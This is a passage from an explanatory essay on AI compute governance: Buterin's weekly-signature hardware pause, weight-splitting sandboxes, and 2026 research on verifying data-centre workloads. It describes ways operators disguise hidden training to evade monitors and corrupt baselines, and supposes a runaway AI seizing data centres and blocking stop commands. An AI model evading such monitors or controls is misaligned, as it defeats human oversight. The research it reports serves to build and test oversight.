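One compromise would be to keep each new model closed for, say, six months so that defenders can use it first, and then release the weights if nothing alarming turns up. Somebody would have to decide what counted as alarming. For those six months, a few companies would also have the kind of lead that Buterin distrusts, and if AI keeps speeding up, that lead could become an enormous advantage.

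### Shared control without open weights

In the last part of his essay, Buterin asks what he would do about safety if he were more convinced that superintelligence was coming and more opposed to open weights, but kept the same morals. The question is useful because someone can reject Plan C and still think it would be mad to publish the weights of a superintelligence.

EconoTimes reports one suggestion that would suit such a person, a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights across jurisdictions so that no single organization could easily control the complete set. A large model processes each request in a long series of layers. In a simple hypothetical version, Switzerland would hold the first third of the layers, Singapore the second and Brazil the last. Every request would have to pass through all three countries, and any of them could stop the model by switching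 off its share. This would spread control without handing out copies, and the countries could reverse their decision later.

It would also be slow and awkward. Signals take a noticeable fraction of a second to cross an ocean and back, which adds up when a model writes its answers one piece at a time. A more serious problem is that whoever trained the model would have had all the weights at some point and might have kept a copy. The countries would also have to supervise the training, or inspect the company closely enough to be sure it had deleted everything. A company willing to accept this would already be giving up most of the lead that Plan C depends on.

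A sandbox also would not affect models that people have already released. Copies will stay on hard drives around the world, but running them requires chips, which Buterin's hardware pause would restrict.

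## How a pause built into AI chips would work

Buterin wants chipmakers to build a pause mechanism into their hardware well before anyone needs it. AI companies would hardly notice it in normal times. If nearly superintelligent systems began doing things that risked a catastrophe, international bodies could use it to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. He described the mechanism in about a paragraph of his January 2025 essay, so much of the engineering is still undecided.

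### The weekly signature

Makers of industrial AI hardware, the kind used in data centers, would add a tamper-resistant trusted chip to every unit. The chip would store the public keys of three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, and would control whether the main processor ran. Laptops, phones and other consumer devices wouldn't have one.

Once a week, each body would use its private key to sign a short message, perhaps "machines may run in week 14". Data centers would download the three signatures, and every trusted chip would check them against its stored keys. If all three were valid, the processor would run for another week; otherwise it would stop. A body that wanted a pause would only have to stop signing. This is safer than sending a stop command, because whoever controlled a data center (its owner, or an AI that had taken it over) could block a command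 by unplugging a cable, but couldn't forge a missing signature.

The message wouldn't identify any particular device, so signatures that allowed one machine to run would work on all of them. If the three bodies tried to cut off only the data centers in China, someone there could copy the signatures from a data center in Texas.

The bodies could still announce a pause and secretly send the signatures to a favored army, which would have no reason to share them. Buterin's optional addition would prevent this by making the trusted chips also require a zero-knowledge proof that somebody had published the signatures on a blockchain, where anyone could copy them. The proof's small size matters more here than its secrecy, because a small component can't store a whole blockchain but can check a short proof about one.

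A trusted chip would also need a reliable way to track the date, which Buterin doesn't discuss. If it took the date from the data center, the owner could set the clock back and reuse an old signature. If it instead ran for 168 hours on each new signature, the owner could leave spare machines off for twenty weeks, save the signatures, and then run those machines for twenty weeks into a pause. So the chip probably needs its own protected clock, with a battery that lasts as long as the processor.

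### Why he chose these features

The ability to pause chips would do little harm to developers until someone used it, because they could keep training models at full speed. Most other ways of slowing AI down burden people as soon as they take effect.

Buterin limits the scheme to industrial hardware because he doesn't want "spy chips or kill switches in consumer laptops". This is also why he aims for 90 to 99 percent rather than 100. Getting the last few percent would require hunting down old gaming computers and forcing harsh measures on small countries. The weekly signature wouldn't inconvenience data centers, which are always online, but people would be furious if their laptops stopped working after a week in the mountains. Buterin sees this as an advantage because he expects it to create strong resistance to extending the scheme to consumers.

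Buterin makes the signatures work for every machine or none because he expects governments to exempt their own armies from any ordinary shutdown order. MEXC, a crypto exchange that carries news, reports a later, more general version of the argument, that safety rules become fragile if they inevitably exempt national security organizations. An army could still order processors without the trusted chip, so Buterin proposes random inspections, which would work well wherever inspectors could get in. If an owner had tampered with 1 percent of the machines at a site, an inspector who tested 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Armies don't like inspectors, but the United States and Russia let each other inspect missile bases for years under arms treaties.

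Buterin also argues that a tenfold or hundredfold cut in compute could decide whether humans win a fast-moving fight with a runaway AI. The design seems better suited to slowing research than to winning such a fight. A pause could take up to a week to start, because the last signatures would stay valid until then. If the AI had spread to hijacked home computers, as Amodei fears, those machines would have no trusted chip to stop them.

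### Registers and location checks

Buterin mentions two simpler proposals, registering AI hardware and verifying its location. A register lists who owns which chips and where they keep them. In one location check, a server sends the chip a random number and times how long the chip takes to sign and return it. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds can't be more than 500 kilometers away.

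Governments have begun to do some of this. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to verify who their customers were, and to prove that those customers verified their own customers, as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China.

These measures show a government where the chips are but don't stop them from running. Someone still has to order each data center to close and punish those that refuse, and may make exceptions. Buterin's weekly signature removes that step, but it only works on hardware that makers haven't built yet. A register can include chips that companies bought years ago, so a serious pause would probably need both.

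Buterin also contrasts his design with a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States race to a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to limit how many machines it runs. He thinks this could combine the flaws of an arms race with those of central control. He makes a similar complaint about export controls, the usual way governments regulate AI hardware, because they are based on the assumption that only the side imposing them can be trusted. If people must accept limits, he would rather apply them equally and do the hard work of getting everyone to agree.

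### How far back a cut would go

A 90 percent cut sounds enormous, but if AI hardware is growing fast, it undoes only a few years of growth. As an illustration, suppose that the world's whole stock of AI compute doubles every nine months. A 90 percent cut leaves a tenth of it, and growing tenfold takes about 3.3 doublings:

log₂(10) × 9 months ≈ 30 months, or 2.5 years.

A 99 percent cut leaves a hundredth. Growing a hundredfold takes twice as many doublings, so this cut undoes about 5 years of growth.

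The scheme would become useful only gradually, because AI chips already sold lack the trusted chip and would keep running during a pause. If every new AI chip had one from January 2027, owners kept all their older chips, and total compute kept doubling every nine months, a pause could stop half of all compute by October 2027, 90 percent by mid-2029, and 99 percent by around the end of 2031.

Whenever the pause came, it would leave the world with the compute it had when the scheme began. In this example that is roughly today's level, which was enough to run the swarm of OpenAI agents that alarmed Amodei. By the time of the pause, better software would also get more out of the same chips.

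Old chips wear out, which would help, although owners who expected a pause would have a good reason to keep them running. Governments could also use a register to find the old chips and order owners to switch them off, but that would bring back the exemptions Buterin wants to avoid.

Some of the people Buterin described in November believe superintelligence is less than three years away. If they are right, a scheme that began next month would only just be able to make a 90 percent cut in time. Buterin's argument for having the capability therefore also supports starting to build it long before people agree it is needed.

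### One missed week

Requiring all three signatures makes accidents likely. As an illustration, suppose each body fails to sign in 0.1 percent of weeks, at random and independently of the others. This is a very good record, with one missed week in about 19 years. But with three bodies and 52 weeks, the chance that at least one of them misses a week during the year is

1 − 0.999^(3 × 52) ≈ 14 percent.

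The world's AI data centers would then stop by accident about once every six or seven years. If any two signatures were enough, a halt would require two bodies to miss the same week. There are three possible pairs, so the chance in a year is about

52 × 3 × 0.001² ≈ 0.02 percent.

The choice of rule also changes who has power over the machines.

| Rule | Accidental halt in a given year | Who can stop the machines | Who can keep them running or restart them |
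|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | about 14 percent | any one body | all three together |
| 2-of-3 | about 0.02 percent | any two bodies | any two bodies |

Under 3-of-3, one body could halt the world's AI by refusing to sign, either out of caution or to get something in return. A pause that everyone expected to last a year could continue until the most reluctant body agreed to end it. Under 2-of-3, two bodies with military ties could keep the machines running over the third's objections, so including a non-military body would achieve much less. An attacker who wanted to keep machines running during a pause would also need to steal only two private keys instead of three.

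A grace period might be a better solution. If each signature stayed valid for two weeks, an accidental halt would require the same body to miss two weeks in a row. All three signatures would still be required, so each body would keep its veto, and the chance of an accidental halt would again be about 0.02 percent a year. However, a pause could then take two weeks to start. Missed signatures also aren't independent in practice, because a war, a court order or a budget dispute could easily keep a body from signing for a month. A grace period long enough to cover that would make the pause nearly useless in an emergency.

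The keys would also have to stay secure for as long as the hardware is in use. The rush to post-quantum cryptography that Mowshowitz described in December shows how quickly confidence in a signature method can disappear. If someone learned to forge the signatures, their machines would keep running during any pause. Makers could allow the trusted chips to accept new keys, but whoever approved those keys would control the pause. Starting with signatures that depend only on the kind of fingerprint function blockchains use would be safer, because they should hold up much better against quantum computers. In some of these methods, a key can safely sign only a limited number of messages, but signing once a week for ten years requires only 520 signatures.

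Buterin doesn't name the three bodies or say exactly what should prompt them to act. Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (September 2026) that experts were considering more generally what an emergency stop would involve and who would decide when to use it.

### Makers who stay out

Suppose the scheme covers almost every chipmaker, but one country builds its own chips without the component and owns 5 percent of the world's AI compute. When the pause starts, everyone else's machines stop, so that country has nearly all the AI compute still running and can use its lead however it likes. If its share were 15 percent, the pause couldn't reach even Buterin's lower target of a 90 percent cut in compute.

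The effect of a pause therefore depends heavily on who owns the compute that keeps running. If it is spread across millions of people's old gaming computers and small server rooms, nobody can easily train a frontier model during the pause. If it belongs to one government, or to a company that bought a lot of chips just before the scheme began, as many would, the pause could cause the concentration of power that Buterin most fears.

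This is a strong reason not to start with a few willing countries. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) also starts with the game theory of why a one-sided slowdown doesn't work, then turns to ways the two countries could check on each other. Buterin's insistence on equal treatment might make the scheme easier for China to accept than a list of American demands, especially if China trusted at least one of the three bodies.

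Restricting supplies could put pressure on chipmakers without a war. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) identifies advanced chips, the lithography machines that print them and high-bandwidth memory as the chokepoints in AI hardware. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced lithography machines, and only a few companies make the memory. If these suppliers sold only to chipmakers that installed the trusted chip, a maker outside the scheme would have to reproduce much of the industry on its own.

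But America and its allies control most of these supplies, so this would be an export control with a different purpose, and it would give China another reason to replace them quickly. Once China could make competitive chips without foreign help, other countries would have little leverage except persuasion, and the scheme would survive only if China wanted it to. The best time to negotiate is therefore probably while China still depends on these supplies, though that is also when the fewest people believe a pause is necessary.

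A country could also join, install the trusted chips and then try to remove them. It would have the machines in its own buildings and as much time as it wanted. The hardware would need to be tested to see whether it could withstand that.

### What else would stop

The all-or-nothing rule allows no exemptions. The machines that help a hospital read scans or a university model protein folding need the same signatures as a frontier company's training cluster, so a pause would stop all of them in the same week. Faced with that much disruption, the three bodies might well hesitate until it was too late, even though people often complain that a pause would be too easy to trigger.

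Buterin argues that the time gained from a pause would be valuable because a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. Covid vaccines are probably the best evidence for this, since scientists developed them in under a year when a new vaccine commonly took about ten. But that speedup was about tenfold, far less than a hundredfold, and it happened because a disease was already killing people. An AI pause might instead begin with a warning that half the public didn't believe.

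The pause would also take compute away from the people preparing defenses. Buterin expects AI to help with much of the defensive work he wants done in that time, yet after a 99 percent cut, the people doing it would have to share the remaining compute with everyone else. Some of the work, such as installing air filters, needs no AI, and governments could stockpile defensive software beforehand. But anyone who expects AI to make the year so productive would need to explain how it could do that with most of the compute switched off.

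Restarting could also be dangerous. Ending a 99 percent cut would multiply the world's available compute by 100 in a single week. Everyone would get their chips back at the same time, which is less dangerous than the hundredfold jump for a single developer that Buterin feared in 2024, but it would still abruptly end a pause meant to slow the transition. The bodies could avoid this by including a speed limit in the weekly message, so that every processor ran at 5 percent of full speed one month and 10 percent the next. The same limit would apply to everyone, which keeps the all-or-nothing principle, and it would let hospitals and defenders keep some of their machines running slowly throughout.

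To address the fear that a pause would never end, makers could similarly have the trusted chips release the processors automatically after, say, two years without a signature. Buterin describes a pause of one to two years, but his weekly signature requirement doesn't enforce that limit.

### From the supercomputer to the laptop

Even a successful pause would only be a stopgap if, as Buterin expects, laptops catch up with today's supercomputers in about five years. They might do so through faster chips and better methods, and researchers could keep improving methods during a pause. If, for illustration, they keep reducing the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a 90 percent cut in available compute would be offset in about 2.1 years. A two-year pause would therefore end just as it stopped having much effect. Offsetting a 99 percent cut would take about 4.2 years. Both estimates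 are probably too short, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and would have less of it during a pause.

His five-year figure is more convincing for running a model than for training one. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a global pause, estimates that training one frontier model today would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, or hundreds of millions of devices. For a single laptop to replace them within five years, laptops and training methods together would have to improve about fiftyfold every year. But Astral Codex Ten says the price of AI output per token (a piece of text, often part of a word) has been falling about fortyfold a year, and at that rate five years looks like a cautious estimate for running a model.

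A hardware pause could probably hold back new frontier models for longer than it could keep existing ones from spreading. If someone had already released the weights of a dangerous model, the pause would make that model expensive to run at first, but running it would get much cheaper each year.

Training AI on scattered machines could shorten the time a pause stays effective, and some builders of decentralized AI are working to make such training practical. Astral Codex Ten puts the largest successful run so far at about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and that run used AI chips in different places rather than home computers. For now, this isn't much of a threat to the scheme. If it becomes one, governments will want to extend the trusted chip to consumer devices. Preventing that would then depend on people finding the weekly signature annoying enough to resist, as Buterin expects.

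### The reply to Sanders

On 17 December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called on X for a moratorium on building the data centers that power AI. He wanted to give democracy a chance to catch up and keep the richest 1 percent from taking all the benefits. Buterin replied the same day with arguments on both sides. According to *Vitalik* (Brenda, 2026), his first argument in favor was "slowdown gud". He also liked the idea of a discussion that distinguished enormous clusters from consumer AI hardware. But he thought a moratorium would be easy to get around, and that building a "pause button" for a more critical moment would be more useful.

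Basu's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* made Buterin's response to Sanders sound more hostile than it was. Sites were still updating or reposting the story in March 2026, so it is easy to mistake for a comment on the bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced on 25 March. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders called the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill would stop new data centers in the United States until national safeguards protected workers, consumers and the environment (Daly, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*).

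Buterin is right that companies could get around a national moratorium on new data centers by building abroad, for example in Abu Dhabi instead of Virginia. A moratorium also leaves existing data centers running. But it needs no new technology and could start at once, whereas a pause button does very little until chipmakers build it into most of the world's AI chips.

The two could also work together. AI chips installed today without the component will keep running through a later pause. If countries stopped building data centers until trusted chips were available, there would be far fewer chips without the component, and the scheme would need less time to reach 90 percent. Buterin doesn't seem to have made this argument, though by November 2026 he was backing a slowdown in the race to build data centers.

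David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal and founded the organization Evitable, is outside crypto but holds a similar view about chips. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, argues that American voters want a pause on AI itself and that stopping AI means targeting the chips. Unlike Buterin, he wants to pause AI now.

### Other hands on the switch

Another design from the crypto world, Buterin's "transparent sandbox", would split a model's weights across jurisdictions, according to EconoTimes. If every request needed all the parts, any holder could stop the model within seconds, much as any signer can block a 3-of-3 signature. Hospitals using other models would be unaffected. The sandbox would also work on today's hardware, without help from chipmakers. But a company would have to give up sole possession of its model to join, and companies that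 didn't join could continue as before. The hardware pause is slower and much blunter, but an AI company couldn't avoid it by refusing to take part, as long as it needed new chips.

Plan A is the most detailed comparable proposal from outside crypto. Chip factories, their customers and data centers would all register with a government and submit to inspections. Companies that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and someone would have to be able to prove that the companies were running the code they claimed. Eventually the chips would have cryptographic software that let either the United States or China stop them at any time. Astral Codex Ten calls the resulting deal "trustless", a favorite word in crypto, because neither side could break it.

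In practice this resembles a 2-of-2 signature held by two governments. It has a political advantage over Buterin's version, since the two countries with the most at stake might trust their own switches more than an international body. But both have large militaries, and if they agreed to exempt them, no third body could block the exemption. Everyone else would depend on their goodwill. To compensate, Plan A would give middle powers a share of the compute when they join and require companies to publish the research behind their models. It would also ban training new open-weight models after 2030, which the hardware pause doesn't require.

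Plan A also covers more of what happens between emergencies. It sets a gradually rising ceiling on AI capabilities, so inspectors would need some form of workload verification to see what the chips were doing. Buterin's trusted chip would only have to check signatures and keep time, which is simpler and reveals nothing about anyone's work. But the three bodies would have only one measure available, and it would be very drastic.

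Both plans depend on hardware that isn't ready. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on the technology that could make a slowdown possible. Astral Codex Ten says the cryptographic version might not be finished in time, and that until it is, the two governments could use cruder kill switches or find other ways to make the data centers easy to stop.

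## What tests of the hardware and the checks have found

A hardware pause needs a component that a chip's owner can't remove or fool. Plan A would eventually need one too, and until then outsiders would need a way to monitor what a data center is doing. Engineers have made more progress on monitoring than on enforcement. In 2026 they showed they could usually tell when a single chip was training a model, even if its operator tried to disguise the work. Nobody seems to have done this across a real frontier data center, and nobody sells an AI chip that would reliably resist tampering by a government with physical access to it.

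### Telling training from other work

Workload verification depends on physical differences between training a model and running one. When a model answers a question, the chip passes data through it in one direction. In training, the chip also works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and then updates the parameters. During the update, the chip mostly waits for data from memory, so it briefly draws less current.

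Nvidia's chips already report readings such as temperature, power draw and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine of these readings once a second on nine types of chip, and taught software to recognize when a chip was training an AI model, with 98.2 percent accuracy. Over five rounds, they disguised training in new ways and taught the software to catch it. The most effective disguise still got past the software more than half the time. It used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, and hid short bursts of this training in long stretches of ordinary use.

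The operator's software passes on these readings, so an operator could record them during a day of permitted work and replay them while training something else. Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the hardware prevents this. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping their own probe to the power cable of an H200, one of Nvidia's data-center chips. From five seconds of measured current, they could distinguish training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, on models that were new to their software.

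They also tested four disguises, each time withholding that disguise from the software until the test. The software caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth, a version of the LoRA trick, only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip in current raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so an operator using the slowest would need more than three times as many chips to finish on time.

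### Kimpson's test

Both teams had to show their software examples of training, and they made it more robust by adding examples of cheating, but a determined government might think of a disguise that nobody has tried. The method in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) needs no examples of training. The operator declares what the chip will do, inspectors record the chip doing it, and software then flags anything that doesn't look like the recording.

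Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 chip for 23.4 hours. The chip's declared activities were reading prompts, generating text and idling. Software split the recording into five-second windows, described the shape of each with 25 numbers, and scored how unusual it was. It raised an alarm when three of five successive windows scored above a threshold. Kimpson then hid training in five ways, such as alternating it with permitted work or using the chip's spare capacity to run both at once.

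The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained prohibited training. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid training episodes of five seconds to four minutes among periods of text generation. The monitor caught all 188 episodes that counted, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. In 47 of them, an alarm was already on when the training began, but Kimpson counted these as caught because the monitor rarely flagged the gaps between episodes.

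This is an impressive result for one clamp on one cable, but the test was small. The model had 168 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, and it ran on a single chip. The disguises didn't adapt to the detector or include the LoRA trick that had caused the most trouble in the earlier studies.

An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during harmless work unrelated to AI, because nobody had declared that work. Inspectors would have to investigate before accusing anyone of training a model.

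### From one chip to 100,000

One false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds tolerable until someone puts a monitor on every chip in a large data center:

100,000 chips × (1 alarm ÷ 8.8 hours) ≈ 11,000 false alarms an hour.

That figure is unreliable because it rests on a single alarm. If false alarms come at random, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 300 to 63,000 an hour. The alarm occurred while the chip was idle, as it was for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. Kimpson monitored less than half an hour of permitted text generation on the test day. That period had no false alarms, but it was too short to rule out a rate of six an hour per chip, or about 600,000 an hour across a busy data center.

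Inspectors could not investigate each of 11,000 alarms an hour, but they might be able to ignore scattered alarms and respond only when hundreds of chips raised alarms at once. Frontier training uses thousands of chips at the same time. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, about 30 of the 100,000 chips would be in alarm at any moment, so a training run on 10,000 chips would be obvious.

This works only if false alarms are independent, and a software update could change the current in every chip at the same time. Kimpson found some reason for concern when software that relied on a short recording from a single day flagged 29 percent of the same kind of permitted work on other days. Recording over several days largely solved the problem for one chip and one small model. A company that serves dozens of models and updates them every week would need repeated visits from the inspectors.

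### When the recording is wrong

The check is only as good as the recording of permitted work, which inspectors make while the operator controls the chip. Kimpson used one set of recordings to train the software to recognize permitted work and another to set the alarm threshold. Mistakes in either set can ruin the check, and some are hard to notice.

| Recordings | Hidden training | What inspectors would notice |
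|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes caught | One false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Only text generation in both sets | Flagged, but the alarm was usually on already | Alarm on for 99.97 percent of idle time |
| Idle time in the threshold set but not the teaching set | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |
| A little training slipped into the threshold set | Hardest disguise missed completely | No increase in false alarms |

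The last failure required adding only 18 windows of training, or a minute and a half, to 340 windows of permitted work. Kimpson had set the threshold so that 5 percent of the recorded windows would score above it, so once training made up 5 percent of the recording, the threshold rose to the scores of the training windows.

An inspector who tested the monitor by openly running some training wouldn't discover that it was corrupted, because it still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training. It missed only the disguised training, which looks more like permitted work. Kimpson therefore recommends testing with examples close to permitted work, and making the recordings under conditions that prevent the operator from training anything. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they compare warheads with a reference warhead, because they first have to be sure that the reference is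 real.

Kimpson also ran Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the new recordings. One detected every run in which training shared the chip with permitted work, but it also labeled all prompt reading as training. The other rarely mislabeled prompt reading but completely failed to detect the hardest disguise. An accuracy of 97 percent in one laboratory is therefore a poor guide to a detector's performance in someone else's data center.

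### How much work a power meter can miss

An agreement might limit the amount of computing as well as the kind. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much hidden work an operator could do without using suspiciously much energy. The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. It depends on the numbers the chip is multiplying, how precisely it stores them and the voltage it runs at, all of which the operator controls. In simplified form, the energy limit is

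hidden operations ≤ [(highest cost − lowest cost) × declared operations + spare overhead energy] ÷ cost of a hidden operation.

The highest and lowest figures are for the energy use of a declared operation, and the overhead covers things like cooling. Suppose a declared operation could plausibly use between 1 and 1.5 units of energy, and a hidden one uses 0.5. The operator runs each declared operation at 1 unit, lets the inspectors assume 1.5, and uses the difference to run one hidden operation. The chip must also have enough time left to do the hidden work.

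In the worst case for Nvidia's A100, an older data-center chip, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the chip could do at full speed in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work can use a cruder, faster format. That is an upper limit, but a schedule the team constructed hid at least 41 percent. When the team assumed that inspectors could re-run the declared work under the same conditions, along with other restrictions, the limit fell to 5.9 percent. In a data center with 100,000 chips, that would still be equivalent to 5,900 chips.

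This is consistent with Kimpson's later experiment, which used rapid changes in current as well as total energy. Total energy is a poor guide to what a running chip is doing, but it reliably indicates whether the chip is running at all, which is all inspectors would need to know during a hardware pause.

### Opening the books

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that frontier companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. He argues that nearly every way of slowing AI down, short of switching the chips off, needs these verified reports. Without them, a company could follow a rule when using the compute that inspectors can see and break it when using the rest.

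He also thinks delaying big training runs isn't enough, because researchers would keep finding better methods through small experiments, and the next run that regulators approved could produce a sudden jump in capability. An agreement would have to limit the experiments as well, but metering a power cable can't show whether an experiment makes AI more capable or safer.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could track its compute use under a limit on capabilities research. The company would log every job with its chip-hours, owner, code and data. AI classifiers and human staff would then sort the jobs, counting any research that also improves capabilities as capabilities research. Every two weeks, the company might publish the totals, along with descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those it had not classed as capabilities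 research. In the paper's examples, capabilities work takes 66 percent of a company's compute without a limit and 20 percent with one.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version could verify a slowdown, because companies under a limit would have strong reasons to game it. They estimate that more robust auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even with those incentives. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported staying within a 20 percent limit on capabilities might be using 26 percent, nearly a third more than allowed. Under a stricter limit of 10 percent, it could be using 16 percent. That would still be a large cut from 66 percent, but the 6 percent error is an estimate by people who favor the scheme, and nobody has yet tested it on a company that was trying to cheat.

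They are particularly worried about companies that pass off capabilities research as something else or do it on another company's compute. A company could do either without anyone lying outright, since staff who want their project to continue will find reasons to call it safety research.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes relying even more on people. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the frontier companies, where they could walk around and read messages, code and compute records. This could begin without any new hardware, but it would expose almost everything a company considers secret to a rival government, which the engineers are trying to avoid.

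### Only running models, or training them too

Negotiators would have to decide whether to ban training in monitored data centers or allow some of it. If they ban it, inspectors need inference-only verification, which checks that the chips only run approved models. If they allow some, inspectors need training verification, which *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes as checking that training keeps to agreed restrictions, such as a compute limit. Lui thinks this is arguably harder, but it would let some useful training continue.

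Kimpson's results suggest that a method that is very good at spotting any training may be nearly useless for telling legal training from illegal training. If an agreement allowed some training, inspectors would have to include it in their recordings of permitted work. But when training made up 7 percent of the recordings the software learned from, it no longer detected any other full training runs.

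Inspectors could check that chips only run approved models by repeating some of the chips' work. They would record the traffic in and out of the machines, pick some answers at random, and run the same model on the same inputs to see whether the outputs match. They would need to repeat only a small share of the answers. If they repeated one in 100,000 and an operator had faked a million, they would expect to catch ten fakes, and the chance of catching none would be about 1 in 20,000. Honest outputs don't always match exactly, because chips round off numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the result. Researchers have built a prototype that deals with this.

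Inspectors could also limit the connections between machines. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates, while chips that run a trained model for users mostly send text. At 10 megabytes a second, a machine would need about 28 hours to send one full update for a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. Developers have methods that share smaller updates less often, so the limit would slow training but might not prevent it.

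A third method uses the cryptographic proofs that Buterin has suggested for confirming which model produced an answer, but these have been far too slow for large models. In March 2026, Offchain Labs, which develops the Arbitrum network on top of Ethereum, described a way to cut the time from about 15 minutes per query to milliseconds, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem*. The operator publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of every step in the calculation, then reveals a few steps that the checker picks at random.

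The faster check is less certain. In a simplified version, if an operator falsified 1 percent of the steps and the checker looked at 100 steps, it would detect the falsification 63 percent of the time. After five such queries, the chance of detecting it at least once would be over 99 percent. Inspectors would still have to account for all the chips doing other work.

An inference-only agreement has another weakness, because developers now improve models partly by having them attempt many problems and training on the best attempts. A company could generate the attempts in a monitored data center, where this would look like normal use, and do the training somewhere small and hidden. Lui warns against putting most of the money and political effort into inference-only verification, though she doesn't consider it useless. The AI Futures Project wants to start with inference verification and add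 training verification later. That order makes sense if the tools for verifying inference will be ready sooner, but negotiators should expect pressure to allow some training before anyone can check it well.

### Prototypes and what isn't ready

The engineers whom Perrigo wrote about in TIME in August have begun to test some of this on real machines. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot that taps the network of a rack of H200s and repeats some of their work. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted racks of slightly older H100 servers with instruments and let a government-funded team attack them. The attackers control the test plan and publish what they find, including the failures. This is a sensible way to test equipment that may have to withstand a hostile state, though a rack is a very small part of a data center.

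Some components are far from ready. Inspectors might want to erase a machine's memory every few minutes so that no partly trained model survives. In an early test, Amodo apparently needed about 24 hours to wipe one rack and still left more than 100 terabytes untouched. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that either frequent wipes or recomputing enough of the chips' outputs to block nearly all hidden communication would probably make training infeasible with current methods. But the author knew of no prototype that met the necessary thresholds.

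More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these methods at a workshop in May. The organizers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), concluded that many of the methods weren't ready to use at scale but recent advances were making them feasible. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-expert's review from early December, concludes that if governments agreed to stop training now, they would probably have to close data centers and use inspectors and satellites to catch cheats. Better tools would let the data centers reopen.

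Governments could stop most large-scale AI training now if they were willing to stop nearly everything else in the same data centers, as Buterin's hardware pause would. The hardware and checks make a pause less disruptive by letting hospitals, businesses and ordinary users keep using AI during it.

### Chips that enforce the rules

The most ambitious designs would build the rules into the hardware. In April 2025, James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple set out a design for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, in a report for ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. An extra processor beside the AI chip would monitor the chip's work and enforce agreed rules, such as a limit on the compute in one training run. A sealed enclosure would protect both from tampering. The design would be open source so that rival governments could inspect it,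 and those governments could update the rules as AI changed.

Buterin's trusted chip would only control whether a processor can run. A flexHEG could allow a hospital's model and block a prohibited training run on the same machine, which would avoid much of the disruption of a hardware pause. But it has to identify what the AI chip is doing, which requires more complicated software with more flaws. Its rules can also be updated, which gives power to whoever approves the updates.

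FlexHEGs are still only a design. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that such schemes depend on tamper-resistant readings and trustworthy monitoring software, neither of which existed yet. The nearest thing on the market is confidential computing, a feature of many new processors that can verify what software is loaded and keep its data encrypted. The workshop's organizers noted that it generally isn't practical for the largest models and requires customers to trust the manufacturer.

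Researchers have defeated commercial secure processors with physical attacks. Such attacks are a serious concern here because the owner of a data center has physical access to the chips and may be a government. *AViD Workshop 2026* advises against relying mainly on what hardware reports from such an adversary's own data center. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore proposes a design without any digital component that both sides would have to trust. Each side could inspect the simple analog parts, and repeated calculations would reveal a device that misreported.

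The trusted chip in a hardware pause holds no secret key that a thief could extract, because it only checks signatures, which takes public keys. Processors that report on their own software do need a secret key, and a thief who extracts one may be able to fake reports from a machine that is doing something else. To get around the trusted chips, an attacker would have to alter them physically. If that took a skilled team one day per chip, 10,000 chips would take one team 27 years, or 100 teams about three months. A government could afford that, but inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing. A flaw that let someone bypass every chip with the same piece of software would be much worse.

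### If someone can forge a signature

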